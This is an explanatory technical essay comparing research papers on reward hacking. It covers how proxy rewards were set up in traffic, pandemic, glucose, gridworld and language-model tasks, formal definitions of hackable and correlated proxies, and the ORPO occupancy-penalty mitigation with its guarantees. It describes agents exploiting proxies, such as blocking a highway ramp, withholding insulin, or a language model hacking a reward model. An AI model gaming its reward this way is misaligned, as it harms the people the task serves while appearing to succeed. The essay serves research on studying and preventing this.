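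Laidlaw and colleagues describe the proxy as the monetary cost of insulin, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also include hospital visits. Adding the visits may not make the proxy safer. If they are priced as in Pan and colleagues' work, the proxy counts only emergencies caused by low blood glucose, which result from too much insulin. An agent that withholds insulin would then lower both costs while the patient's glucose rises.

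The reversal may have started with a table in the 2022 paper, though that is a guess. The table's objective column gives the true goal for the traffic and pandemic tasks, and its glucose entry is "minimize health risk". Read alone, that entry makes health the true reward, as in the later papers. But the proxy column of the same row lists "risk in place of cost", which fits the 2022 account of the experiment, so the objective entry is probably a slip. The papers' text doesn't show whether the 2022 code matched its description.

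Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that their configurations match those of both earlier papers except in the gridworld. If the 2022 text is accurate, that can't be true for glucose, because the two earlier papers describe opposite rewards.

The swap matters partly because reward hacking is not symmetric. In a given dataset, the correlation between cheap treatment and good health is the same whichever one is the proxy, but the damage from optimising the proxy depends on which one it is. An agent that pursues only health can waste some insulin, while an agent that pursues only savings can ruin the patient's health. In Laidlaw's experiments, the agent trained on cost with no mitigation scored about eight times worse on health than the reference policy.

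So the 2022 results for glucose don't apply to the later version. In 2022, the true reward fell as networks grew, without a sudden shift, but those agents were trained on health and graded on cost. The later papers use a single network size for glucose, so they don't show whether agents trained on cost would shift suddenly as networks grew. I still think the later version is the better test of a remedy, since few people would object to an agent that makes patients healthier but spends more on insulin.

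### Where the reference policies come from

In 2022, only the detection task had reference policies, one for each subtask. Pan and colleagues chose them from small and medium-sized networks because these had reached a reasonable true reward without hacking. The reference policy for the blocked ramp has a single hidden layer of four units. Such a network is safe largely because it isn't capable enough to find the exploit.

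Laidlaw and colleagues needed a reference policy for every task, because their method penalises the trained policy for differing from it. The traffic reference policy copies human driving. For the pandemic, they trained a policy to imitate a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments had used, all taken from the baselines of Kompella and colleagues. For glucose, they imitated a PID controller, a standard formula that sets the dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. These policies are safe because they copy behaviour that people already accept.

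In all three simulators, Laidlaw's agents also start training as copies of the reference policy, so an agent that learns to park on the ramp has moved away from human-like driving.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept this starting point and the pandemic reference policy, but replaced the traffic and glucose references with policies learned from only a few demonstrations. They wanted to study a designer who has no high-performing policy to use as a reference. This setting is harder for any penalty that keeps the agent near the reference, because a strong penalty keeps the agent close to a mediocre policy, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.

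### The gridworld and the language model

The tomato gridworld is a toy environment that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. A robot moves around a small grid and should water every tomato. One square holds a sprinkler, and a robot standing there perceives all the tomatoes as watered. The proxy rewards the robot for tomatoes that look watered, so the best policy under the proxy is to go to the sprinkler and stay there.

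Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mistakenly list the tomato gridworld among the environments that Pan and colleagues used. Pan and colleagues mention it only as an example from earlier work, and Laidlaw and colleagues ran it alongside the three simulators.

The two later papers also use different gridworlds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved the tomatoes to make the task harder. They also trained their reference policy in a layout with only a few tomatoes, so in the full grid it visits just three tomato squares. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference policy on the true reward in the full task, then made it act at random 10% of the time to leave room for improvement.

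Laidlaw and colleagues also added a language-model task. The policy, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, answers written instructions. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters. For the true reward, they used a larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, because they considered it more robust.

The weakness of this task is that its true reward is itself a learned approximation of what people want, whereas the traffic simulator measures commute time directly. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack the larger model too, given enough optimisation. They therefore didn't train a policy on the true reward, so the task has no ceiling score like the one in each simulator.

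### Comparing scores across the papers

The differences in set-up already make it risky to put a number from one paper beside a number from another. The papers also report their numbers differently. Laidlaw and colleagues give the median true reward over five training runs with different random seeds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the mean over three, and their main plots use a rescaled score:

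$$\text{scaled score}=\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}},R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}.$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is an agent trained directly on the true reward. Therefore, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ scores 0 and $\pi_{\text{true}}$ scores 1.

This makes the environments easier to compare, but the score depends on how good the reference policy is. In Laidlaw's traffic task, the reference policy scores −2,280 and the agent trained on the true reward scores −930. A policy at −1,600 would have a scaled score of 0.50. If the reference policy had scored −4,000, the same policy would get 0.78.

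The plots also show every score below −1 as −1. Laidlaw's ramp-blocking agent, with a return of −57,380, would have a scaled score of about −41 but appear at −1. A policy with a return of −3,630 would appear at the same point, although it is far less harmful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the unscaled returns in an appendix.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used shorter training runs than Laidlaw, because they have to train a new policy after every change to the reward. Multiplying batch size by the number of iterations gives 1.5 million steps for a glucose policy, compared with 50 million in Laidlaw's experiments. In traffic the gap is small, 8 million steps compared with 10 million, because their batch is twice as large as Laidlaw's, although their paper describes the batches as reduced. They checked that shorter training on the proxy reward still produced reward hacking, and that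 shorter training on the true reward still came close to the best return they could reach.

Settings can also change between versions of a paper. For the pandemic environment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took 0.06 from Laidlaw's work as the best penalty strength. In the revised version of Laidlaw's paper, the best strength for that penalty is 0.12, though the difference in score between the two strengths is smaller than the spread between seeds at 0.12.

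The two later papers' tests are still most alike in the pandemic environment. Both papers describe the same rewards and use the same reference policy, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained each policy for about 380,000 simulated days, while Laidlaw and colleagues trained each for about a million.

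## When does a misleading proxy count as reward hacking?

An agent that hacks its reward gains proxy reward and loses true reward. To judge whether a particular policy does this, we need a baseline for its true reward and a criterion for which rewards count as proxies.

Laidlaw and colleagues set two requirements for a definition of reward hacking. It must exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. If a designer trains an agent on the negative of the true reward, the true reward will fall, but this is hardly reward hacking, because nobody had any reason to expect a better result. The definition must also say how low the true reward has to fall to count as reward hacking. A language model that optimises a learned reward for too long may start writing nonsense, which is a clear case. It may instead write mediocre answers, which is less clear. Few agents reach the best possible true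 reward, so a definition that counted every shortfall would cover nearly all of them.

Some earlier work on robust reinforcement learning assumed that the proxy and the true reward differ by at most a fixed amount in every state. Laidlaw and colleagues reject this assumption because in many realistic cases the difference is arbitrarily large in some states, and agents tend to exploit those states.

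### Why almost every proxy is hackable in the strict sense

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J(\pi,R_1)<J(\pi',R_1)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R_2)>J(\pi',R_2).$$

A proxy reward is hackable if one policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable, and an agent that raises its proxy return can never lower its true return. Ties are allowed, so two policies may have the same proxy return but different true returns.

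The condition covers every pair of policies because Skalse and colleagues did not want to assume anything about how training proceeds. Reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy and sometimes changes suddenly to a new kind of behaviour.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between, this proxy is unhackable. A plan with a higher proxy score than another cleans at least one more of the two counted rooms, so its true reward is at least as high even if only the other plan cleans the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which earns more true reward.

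The two-room proxy that looked safe becomes hackable if the robot can act at random some of the time. Plan A cleans only the attic, while Plan B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with a probability of 90%. Plan A has the higher expected proxy reward, 1 to 0.9, but Plan B has the higher expected true reward, 1.9 to 1. Randomness lets the plans' proxy rewards differ by only a tenth of a room, while cleaning the kitchen still adds a whole room to the true reward.

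Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones. Under these conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The reason is that the return is linear in the occupancy measure. Write the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ as vectors, with one entry for each pair of state and action. A small change $d$ in occupancy then changes the proxy return by $\tilde R\cdot d$ and the true return by $R\cdot d$. If the two vectors point in different directions, with an angle $\theta$ between them, take $d$ proportional to $\tilde R/|\tilde R|-R/|R|$. This gives

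$$\tilde R\cdot d\;\propto\;|\tilde R|(1-\cos\theta)>0,\qquad R\cdot d\;\propto\;-|R|(1-\cos\theta)<0,$$

so the proxy return rises and the true return falls. (Strictly, the vectors should include only the part of each reward that a possible change in occupancy can affect.) The argument needs only a little room to move in every direction around some policy. For this reason, it doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

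Laidlaw and colleagues summarise the result by saying that an unhackable proxy must be a multiple of the true reward. This is slightly too strong, since adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but designers still have little freedom in choosing an unhackable proxy.

Useful unhackable proxies are more often possible when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues stated that if such a set contains at least two policies with different occupancy measures, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the occupancy measures not all lie on one line. The original condition fails, for example, when there are only two policies and the true reward prefers one of them. Any proxy that isn't indifferent then either agrees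 and is equivalent, or disagrees and is hackable. The corrected result has limited practical use because a neural network can usually adjust its action probabilities by small amounts, so its possible policies don't form a finite set.

By this standard, all nine of the 2022 proxies are presumably hackable, including the four that did no harm. For example, the traffic proxy that gives too little weight to acceleration will rank some slightly faster policy above a much smoother one that the true reward prefers. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It treats a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as seriously as the reverse, even though an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to find a policy with low proxy reward. They also stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. They suggest ignoring disagreements that reduce true reward only slightly,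 or weighting each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it.

### Correlation on ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that a designer looks for a proxy reward that tracks the goal within some ordinary range of behaviour. When average speed is the proxy for traffic flow, that range is normal human driving. The reference policy represents this ordinary behaviour.

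A reward $\tilde R$ counts as a correlated proxy for $R$ if the two have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]>0.$$

The $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The formula is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each state-action pair weighted by the share of discounted time the reference policy spends there.

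Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R).$$

A proxy counts as reasonable under this definition if it correlates with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it achieves a lower true return than the reference policy does.

A proxy can correlate well with the true reward even when maximizing the proxy would be disastrous. This can happen in an invented traffic system with three states, where a policy can choose how much time to spend in each.

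| State | Reference policy's time | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free flow | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Congestion | 49.5% | −1 | −1 |
| Blocked ramp | 1% | 2 | −5 |

Under the reference policy, the mean proxy reward is 0.02 and the mean true reward is −0.05. The variances are 1.0296 and 1.2375. The mean product of the two rewards is $0.99\times1+0.01\times(-10)=0.89$, and subtracting the product of the means gives a covariance of 0.891. The correlation is therefore

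$$r=\frac{0.891}{\sqrt{1.0296\times1.2375}}\approx0.79.$$

The proxy is hackable despite its correlation of 0.79, which most designers would be pleased with. The best policy under the proxy blocks the ramp all the time, which earns 2 in proxy reward and −5 in true reward. This policy is hacking because its true reward is far below the reference policy's −0.05.

If the reference policy never blocked the ramp, the correlation would be 1, but the policy that maximizes the proxy would still block it. The correlation doesn't limit how much the two rewards can differ in states that the reference policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this an advantage of the definition, because it lets a reward qualify as a proxy even if it is badly wrong in unusual states.

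The definition also covers rewards that a network learns from data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the network's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\varepsilon$. An error of 10% therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9. As in the traffic example, this accuracy may not extend to behaviour outside the data.

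### Evidence from the simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition on the three simulators, the tomato gridworld and the language-model task. They plotted proxy against true reward for states and actions sampled from each reference policy, and found a positive correlation in all five. Then they trained a policy on each proxy with no mitigation and made the same plots for the trained policies. The correlation no longer held, and the trained policies usually reached states and actions with high proxy reward and low true reward, which the reference policy was very unlikely to reach.

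The three-state example behaves the same way. For a policy that blocks the ramp 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between free flow and congestion, the correlation is about −0.77.

The true reward also fell below the threshold everywhere. These are the median scores over five training runs:

| Environment | True reward, reference policy | True reward, trained on proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
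| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 |

The definition covers five cases that people already regarded as reward hacking, but this tests only whether it catches clear cases. The four proxies that did no harm in 2022 would have been a good test of whether it also excludes harmless proxies, but the later papers dropped them.

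Part of the positive correlation may come from terms that the proxy and the true reward share, since a shared term tends to push the correlation up however badly the remaining terms match. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which adopts the same definition, lists the terms for two of the simulators. In traffic, both rewards include acceleration and the gap between cars, with the same weights, and differ only in that one uses speed and the other uses commute time. In the pandemic, the true reward has all the terms of the proxy plus political cost. Glucose has no such overlap, because each reward consists of a single quantity.

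The same paper sets $r$ to 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose. These are settings for a training method, not measured correlations. Each is the value, out of several tried, whose policy had the best worst-case return. The 0.3 for traffic therefore doesn't mean that speed is a poor guide to commute time in ordinary driving.

### Why the 2022 correlations can differ

In 2022, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for only one pair, the merge layout with average speed in place of commute time. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for nominally the same pair, but both results can be right because the two groups measured different things.

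Pan and colleagues computed a Pearson correlation across 30 whole runs, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two rewards at individual steps. In the three-state example, suppose that half of the runs never block the ramp, the other half block it 2% of the time, and every run splits its remaining time evenly between free flow and congestion. The combined steps are mostly free flow and congestion, in the same proportions as in the table, so the correlation across steps is 0.79. Within each run, however, free flow and congestion cancel out, so a run that blocks the ramp for a share $q$ of the time averages $2q$ in proxy reward and $-5q$ in true reward. Because the runs' averages differ only through the blocked ramp, the correlation across runs is −1.

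The policies differed too. Pan and colleagues used a checkpoint from the first 1% of training, which has barely learned to drive, and the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward, which may already be blocking the ramp. Neither represents the ordinary human driving that Laidlaw and colleagues had in mind.

Thirty runs also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the two rewards were unrelated and roughly normally distributed across runs, the measured correlation would still be below −0.36 or above 0.36 about one time in 20.

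The 2022 figures still help indicate how much harm to expect. Pan and colleagues note in their appendix that highly correlated pairs did not lead to hacking, while the negatively correlated pair led to the most. Some positively correlated pairs also led to hacking, so a positive value doesn't guarantee safety under either method.

### How much depends on the reference policy

Whether a reward counts as a proxy depends on the reference policy. In the three-state example, suppose the reference policy blocks the ramp a fraction $q$ of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two states. The covariance of the two rewards is $(1-q)(1-10q)$, which is positive only if $q$ is below 10%. At 10%, the correlation is zero and the definition no longer applies. If an agent then learns to block the ramp permanently, its true reward still drops from −0.5 to −5, but the definition doesn't count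 this as reward hacking.

This verdict makes some sense, because a designer whose accepted policy blocked the ramp that often would have had many chances to notice that speed was a bad measure. Still, the agent's behaviour and the harm it does are the same as before.

The threshold also depends on the reference policy. A policy that blocks the ramp 30% of the time and has free flow for the other 70% earns a true reward of $0.7-1.5=-0.8$. This is well below the original reference policy's −0.05, so the policy is hacking. A poor reference policy might instead spend 94% of its time in congestion, 5% in free flow and 1% blocking the ramp. The correlation is still positive under this reference, at about 0.23, but its true reward is only −0.94. The policy that blocks the ramp 30% of the time improves on that, so it no longer counts as reward hacking.

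Two papers that use different reference policies in the same simulator could therefore disagree about whether a given policy is hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the threshold because a designer whose trained policy falls below it may be better off using the reference policy. The definition also already includes the reference policy, and a mediocre result that still beats it need not count as hacking. The threshold is therefore a good test of whether training was worthwhile. It is less good at identifying exploitation, since a policy can exploit the proxy in one respect and still beat the reference policy because it improved in others.

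The opposite mistake is also possible. An agent that trains badly on the proxy, and ends up with less proxy reward and less true reward than the reference policy, seems to meet the condition for hacking although it has exploited nothing. Laidlaw's earlier detection experiment avoided this with a stricter test that also required a gain in proxy reward.

Nobody appears to have published an objection to the threshold itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the definition as less strict than Skalse's and use it to state a guarantee for their own method. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* notes instead that a designer can estimate $r$ only approximately and has no principled way to choose its value. This matters for mitigation because Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from the definition, and the penalty strength in that guarantee depends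 on $r$.

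## Why penalise the states a policy visits and not only its actions?

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually add a penalty to stop the model from exploiting its proxy reward. They start from a model that already writes sensible text, which serves as the reference policy, and they subtract reward as the trained model's choice of words departs from it. In the notation used so far, they maximise

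$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\,(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

This is an action penalty. It compares the two policies' action distributions at each state the trained policy visits and takes the discounted average. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Laidlaw and colleagues instead propose an occupancy penalty, which compares the share of time each policy spends in each state or state-action pair.

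### How small changes of action add up

The glucose simulator shows the problem with penalising only actions. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. The two action distributions stay close, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reference policy draws each five-minute dose from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.14 units and a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 40 units a day, and that another policy has the same spread but a mean of 0.12. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the KL divergence is half the squared difference in means, measured in standard deviations, so here it is $0.4^2/2=0.08$ at every step. Hardly any single dose would look odd, but the patient gets almost six units less each day. The action penalty stays at 0.08 per step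 however long this continues, while an occupancy penalty grows as the patient spends more time at glucose levels that are rare under the reference policy.

An action penalty can also be larger for an improvement than for a disaster. The 2024 version of the paper has an environment with two states. The agent earns nothing per step in the first and 1 per step in the second, and it can't leave the second. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and the reference policy switches with a probability of 1% per step, which gives a return of about 0.50. A policy that never switches has a return of 0, and its average KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.010. A policy that switches immediately has a return of 0.99 and a divergence of 0.046, so for any positive $\lambda$ the penalty on this improvement is more than four times as large as the penalty on never switching.

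The revised version has a more damaging example, with four states and a correlated proxy. These are the values for a correlation of 0.5:

| State | Possible moves | Reference policy's time | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 37.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | stay | 37.5% | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | stay, or leave for state 4 | 12.5% | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | stay | 12.5% | 1 | −1 |

With $\gamma=0.99$, the reference policy has a 1% chance of leaving state 3 at each step. If a new policy raises that to 2%, the share of time in state 3 falls to 8.3% and the share in state 4 rises to 16.7%, so the proxy return rises by 0.083 and the true return falls by the same amount. The average KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions is only 0.00033, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 250 for the penalty to cancel the gain in proxy return.

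A discount factor closer to 1 makes this worse. With $\gamma=0.999$, the reference policy in this construction leaves with probability 0.1%, and the harmful policy doubles that to 0.2%. The loss of true reward is still 0.083, but the divergence is ten times smaller, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 2,500. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the difference in action probabilities shrinks to zero, while the loss approaches $(1-r)/6$.

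Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction to prove their Theorem A.5, which covers action penalties based on any f-divergence (a family that includes KL and chi-squared) and scaled by any increasing function. For any such penalty and any correlation $r$ between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true return.

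The proof fixes the penalty first and then constructs an environment where it fails. The theorem therefore rules out any formula for $\lambda$ that depends only on the correlation and is safe in every environment. A designer may still find a $\lambda$ that works in a given environment.

### A guarantee based on occupancy

The return is a sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, so two policies can differ in return only as far as they differ in occupancy:

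$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\big)R(s,a).$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference in return between $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at most the sum of $|\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|$. The 2024 version relied on this bound. A similar bound for action distributions has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at the simulators' discount factor.

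That bound limits the damage without using anything the designer knows about the proxy. In the revised version, Laidlaw and colleagues add the assumption that the proxy has a correlation $r$ with the true reward under the reference policy, and they measure the difference in occupancy by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}.$$

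Write $G$ for a policy's gain in true return over the reference policy, divided by $\sigma_R$, and $g$ for its gain in proxy return, divided by $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Their Theorem 5.1 holds for any policy that never enters a state-action pair the reference policy never visits:

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The right side depends only on the gain in proxy reward, the divergence and $r$. If it is positive, the new policy gets more true reward than the reference policy, so it isn't reward hacking.

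The proof is short. Let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The difference $e=\tilde Z-rZ$ is the part of the proxy reward that the true reward does not account for. Under the reference policy, $e$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1-2r^2+r^2=1-r^2$. Under the trained policy, its mean is usually positive, because training moves the agent towards states that the proxy overrates. We need to limit that mean, which we can write as

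$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e]=\sum_{s,a}(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})\,e=\sum_{s,a}\Big(\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\;e\Big)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}}\right).$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. The squares of the first factor add up to $1-r^2$, the variance of $e$. The squares of the second add up to $\chi^2$. Therefore

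$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]-r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z]\le\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2},$$

and solving for $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z]$ gives the theorem.

The penalty strength follows directly. Multiplying the right side of the theorem by $r\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and dropping the constant leaves an objective to maximise:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

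The penalty weight $\lambda$ is zero for a perfect proxy and 87% of the proxy's standard deviation, $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, when the proxy's correlation with the true reward, $r$, is 0.5. A designer can measure $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ by running the reference policy but has to guess $r$.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying seven strengths in the three simulators and the tomato gridworld, rather than calculating it from a measured $r$. According to their published settings, the strengths ran from 1% to 100% of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. For the better of the two occupancy penalties (with or without actions), the best strength was 20% in all four environments. The formula would give 20% only if the correlation were 0.98 in each. Four such different environments are unlikely to have the same very high correlation, so a penalty well below the guaranteed strength is probably enough in practice.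 The theorem has to cover the worst true reward that fits the assumption, and the actual true reward may be much less adverse.

### The bound applied to the blocked ramp

In the three-state traffic example, the reference policy spends 49.5% of its time in free flow, 49.5% in congestion and 1% blocking the ramp. The correlation is 0.79.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a second bound from the same assumption. The paper calculates the lowest return that a policy could have under any true reward with correlation $r$. In the notation of Theorem 5.1, the gain in true reward $G$ is at least

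$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The table applies both bounds to three policies. All gains are in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Free flow / congestion / blocked | $\chi^2$ | Gain guaranteed by Theorem 5.1 | Gain guaranteed by the second bound | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 99 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 96.4% / 0% / 3.6% | 1.01 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

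Always blocking the ramp raises the proxy return by almost two standard deviations, but the penalty is three times as large as this gain. The policy that mostly trades congestion for free flow has a smaller proxy gain but is guaranteed to be an improvement. The second bound is tighter for all three policies. It is exact for two of them because, with only three states, the mean, variance and correlation leave two possible true rewards. A real simulator has far more states, so these statistics would leave the true reward much less certain.

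The policy in the last row maximises the penalised objective from Theorem 5.1. It blocks the ramp 3.6 times as often as the reference policy, so the penalty has only limited the exploit. Its true return is still much higher than the reference policy's because it avoids congestion altogether. A guarantee about the total return allows some additional harm if there is enough improvement elsewhere.

### Why chi-squared and not KL

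Both divergences depend on the ratio $\rho=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, which is how many times as often the trained policy visits a state-action pair as the reference policy does. KL is the trained policy's average of $\log\rho$, and chi-squared is its average of $\rho-1$. For the policy that always blocks the ramp, $\rho$ is 100, so KL is 4.6 and chi-squared is 99, with a square root of 9.9. If the reference policy had blocked the ramp only a millionth of the time, KL would rise to 13.8, but the square root of chi-squared would rise to 1,000.

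The penalty has to grow this fast because a state the reference policy rarely visits can have an extremely high proxy reward without affecting the proxy's standard deviation much. If the reference policy spends a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in a state, the proxy reward there can be up to about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ standard deviations above the mean, or 1,000 standard deviations when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. A policy that spends 1% of its time in such a state gains 10 standard deviations of proxy reward. The square root of the chi-squared divergence is also 10, while the KL divergence is only 0.08.

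The square root also matters when the change in policy is small. Close to the reference policy, KL grows with the square of the change, while the gain in proxy reward grows in proportion to it. A KL penalty is therefore always smaller than the proxy gain from a small enough harmful change. In the four-state example, moving a share $d$ of time from state 3 to state 4 raises the proxy return by $2d$. An occupancy KL penalty is about $8\lambda d^2$, which is less than the gain whenever $d$ is below $1/(4\lambda)$. The square root of chi-squared is $4d$, so at the strength given by the theorem, the penalty is $3.5d$, which exceeds the gain however small $d$ is.

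### How ORPO works

A traffic simulator has far too many states for anyone to count visits to each. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), the algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues, estimates the ratio $\rho$ from samples instead. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the trained policy and the reference policy, and collect the same number of trajectories from each.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell which policy a state-action pair came from.
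3. Use the discriminator's scores to estimate chi-squared and to lower the reward wherever the trained policy goes too often.
4. Update the trained policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

The discriminator gives each pair a score $d(s,a)$, and its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d(s,a)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\big[\log(1+e^{d(s,a)})\big].$$

The first term favours high scores for the trained policy's data, and the second favours low scores for the reference policy's data. For a single pair, setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives $e^d=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. A perfectly trained discriminator therefore outputs $\log\rho$, even though neither occupancy measure is known. Averaging $e^d-1$ over the trained policy's data gives an estimate $\hat\chi^2$ of the divergence.

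PPO can only maximise a sum of rewards, so the penalty has to become a reward for each step. The gradient of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ shows how to do this, because increasing the time spent in one pair changes $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at a rate of $\rho/\sqrt{\chi^2}$. ORPO therefore uses the adjusted reward

$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\big(e^{d(s,a)}-1\big).$$

The −1 shifts every reward by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. For the three-state policy that always blocks the ramp, the theorem's $\lambda$ is 0.62. The adjusted reward is $2-\frac{0.62}{9.9}\times99$, or about −4.2, for blocking and about 1.06 for free flow, so the next PPO update will move the policy away from blocking. The adjusted rewards depend on the current policy, so they have to be recalculated in every round.

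For an occupancy KL penalty, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda d(s,a)$ instead. In states that the trained policy rarely visits, the bonus for returning then grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches zero, because it depends on $\log\rho$. Under chi-squared, the bonus can't exceed $\lambda/\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}$.

The discriminator can also use states alone, which leaves the agent free to reach the same states by different actions. The theorem still holds in this case if both rewards depend only on the state.

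### What estimation errors do to the guarantee

Theorem 5.1 uses the actual divergence, but ORPO trains on an estimate. Suppose the discriminator estimates the ratio for the blocked ramp as 10 when it is really 100. The estimated chi-squared is then 9 instead of 99, and the calculated guarantee for always blocking the ramp rises from −5.3 to +0.14. This one error makes the worst policy in the example look like a safe improvement, although the actual change is still −4.4.

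Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator's output with the exact log ratio in the glucose environment, and the two matched well. To keep training stable, they had to limit how much the discriminator could change the reward at each step and drop the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating chi-squared. Without the limit, numerical errors stopped training, but making the limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results.

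The limit is necessary in practice, but it caps the penalty in exactly the states where chi-squared is supposed to be much stricter than KL. Dropping the extreme values will usually lower $\hat\chi^2$, which makes the penalty per step larger, so the two adjustments, neither of which is part of the theorem, partly offset each other.

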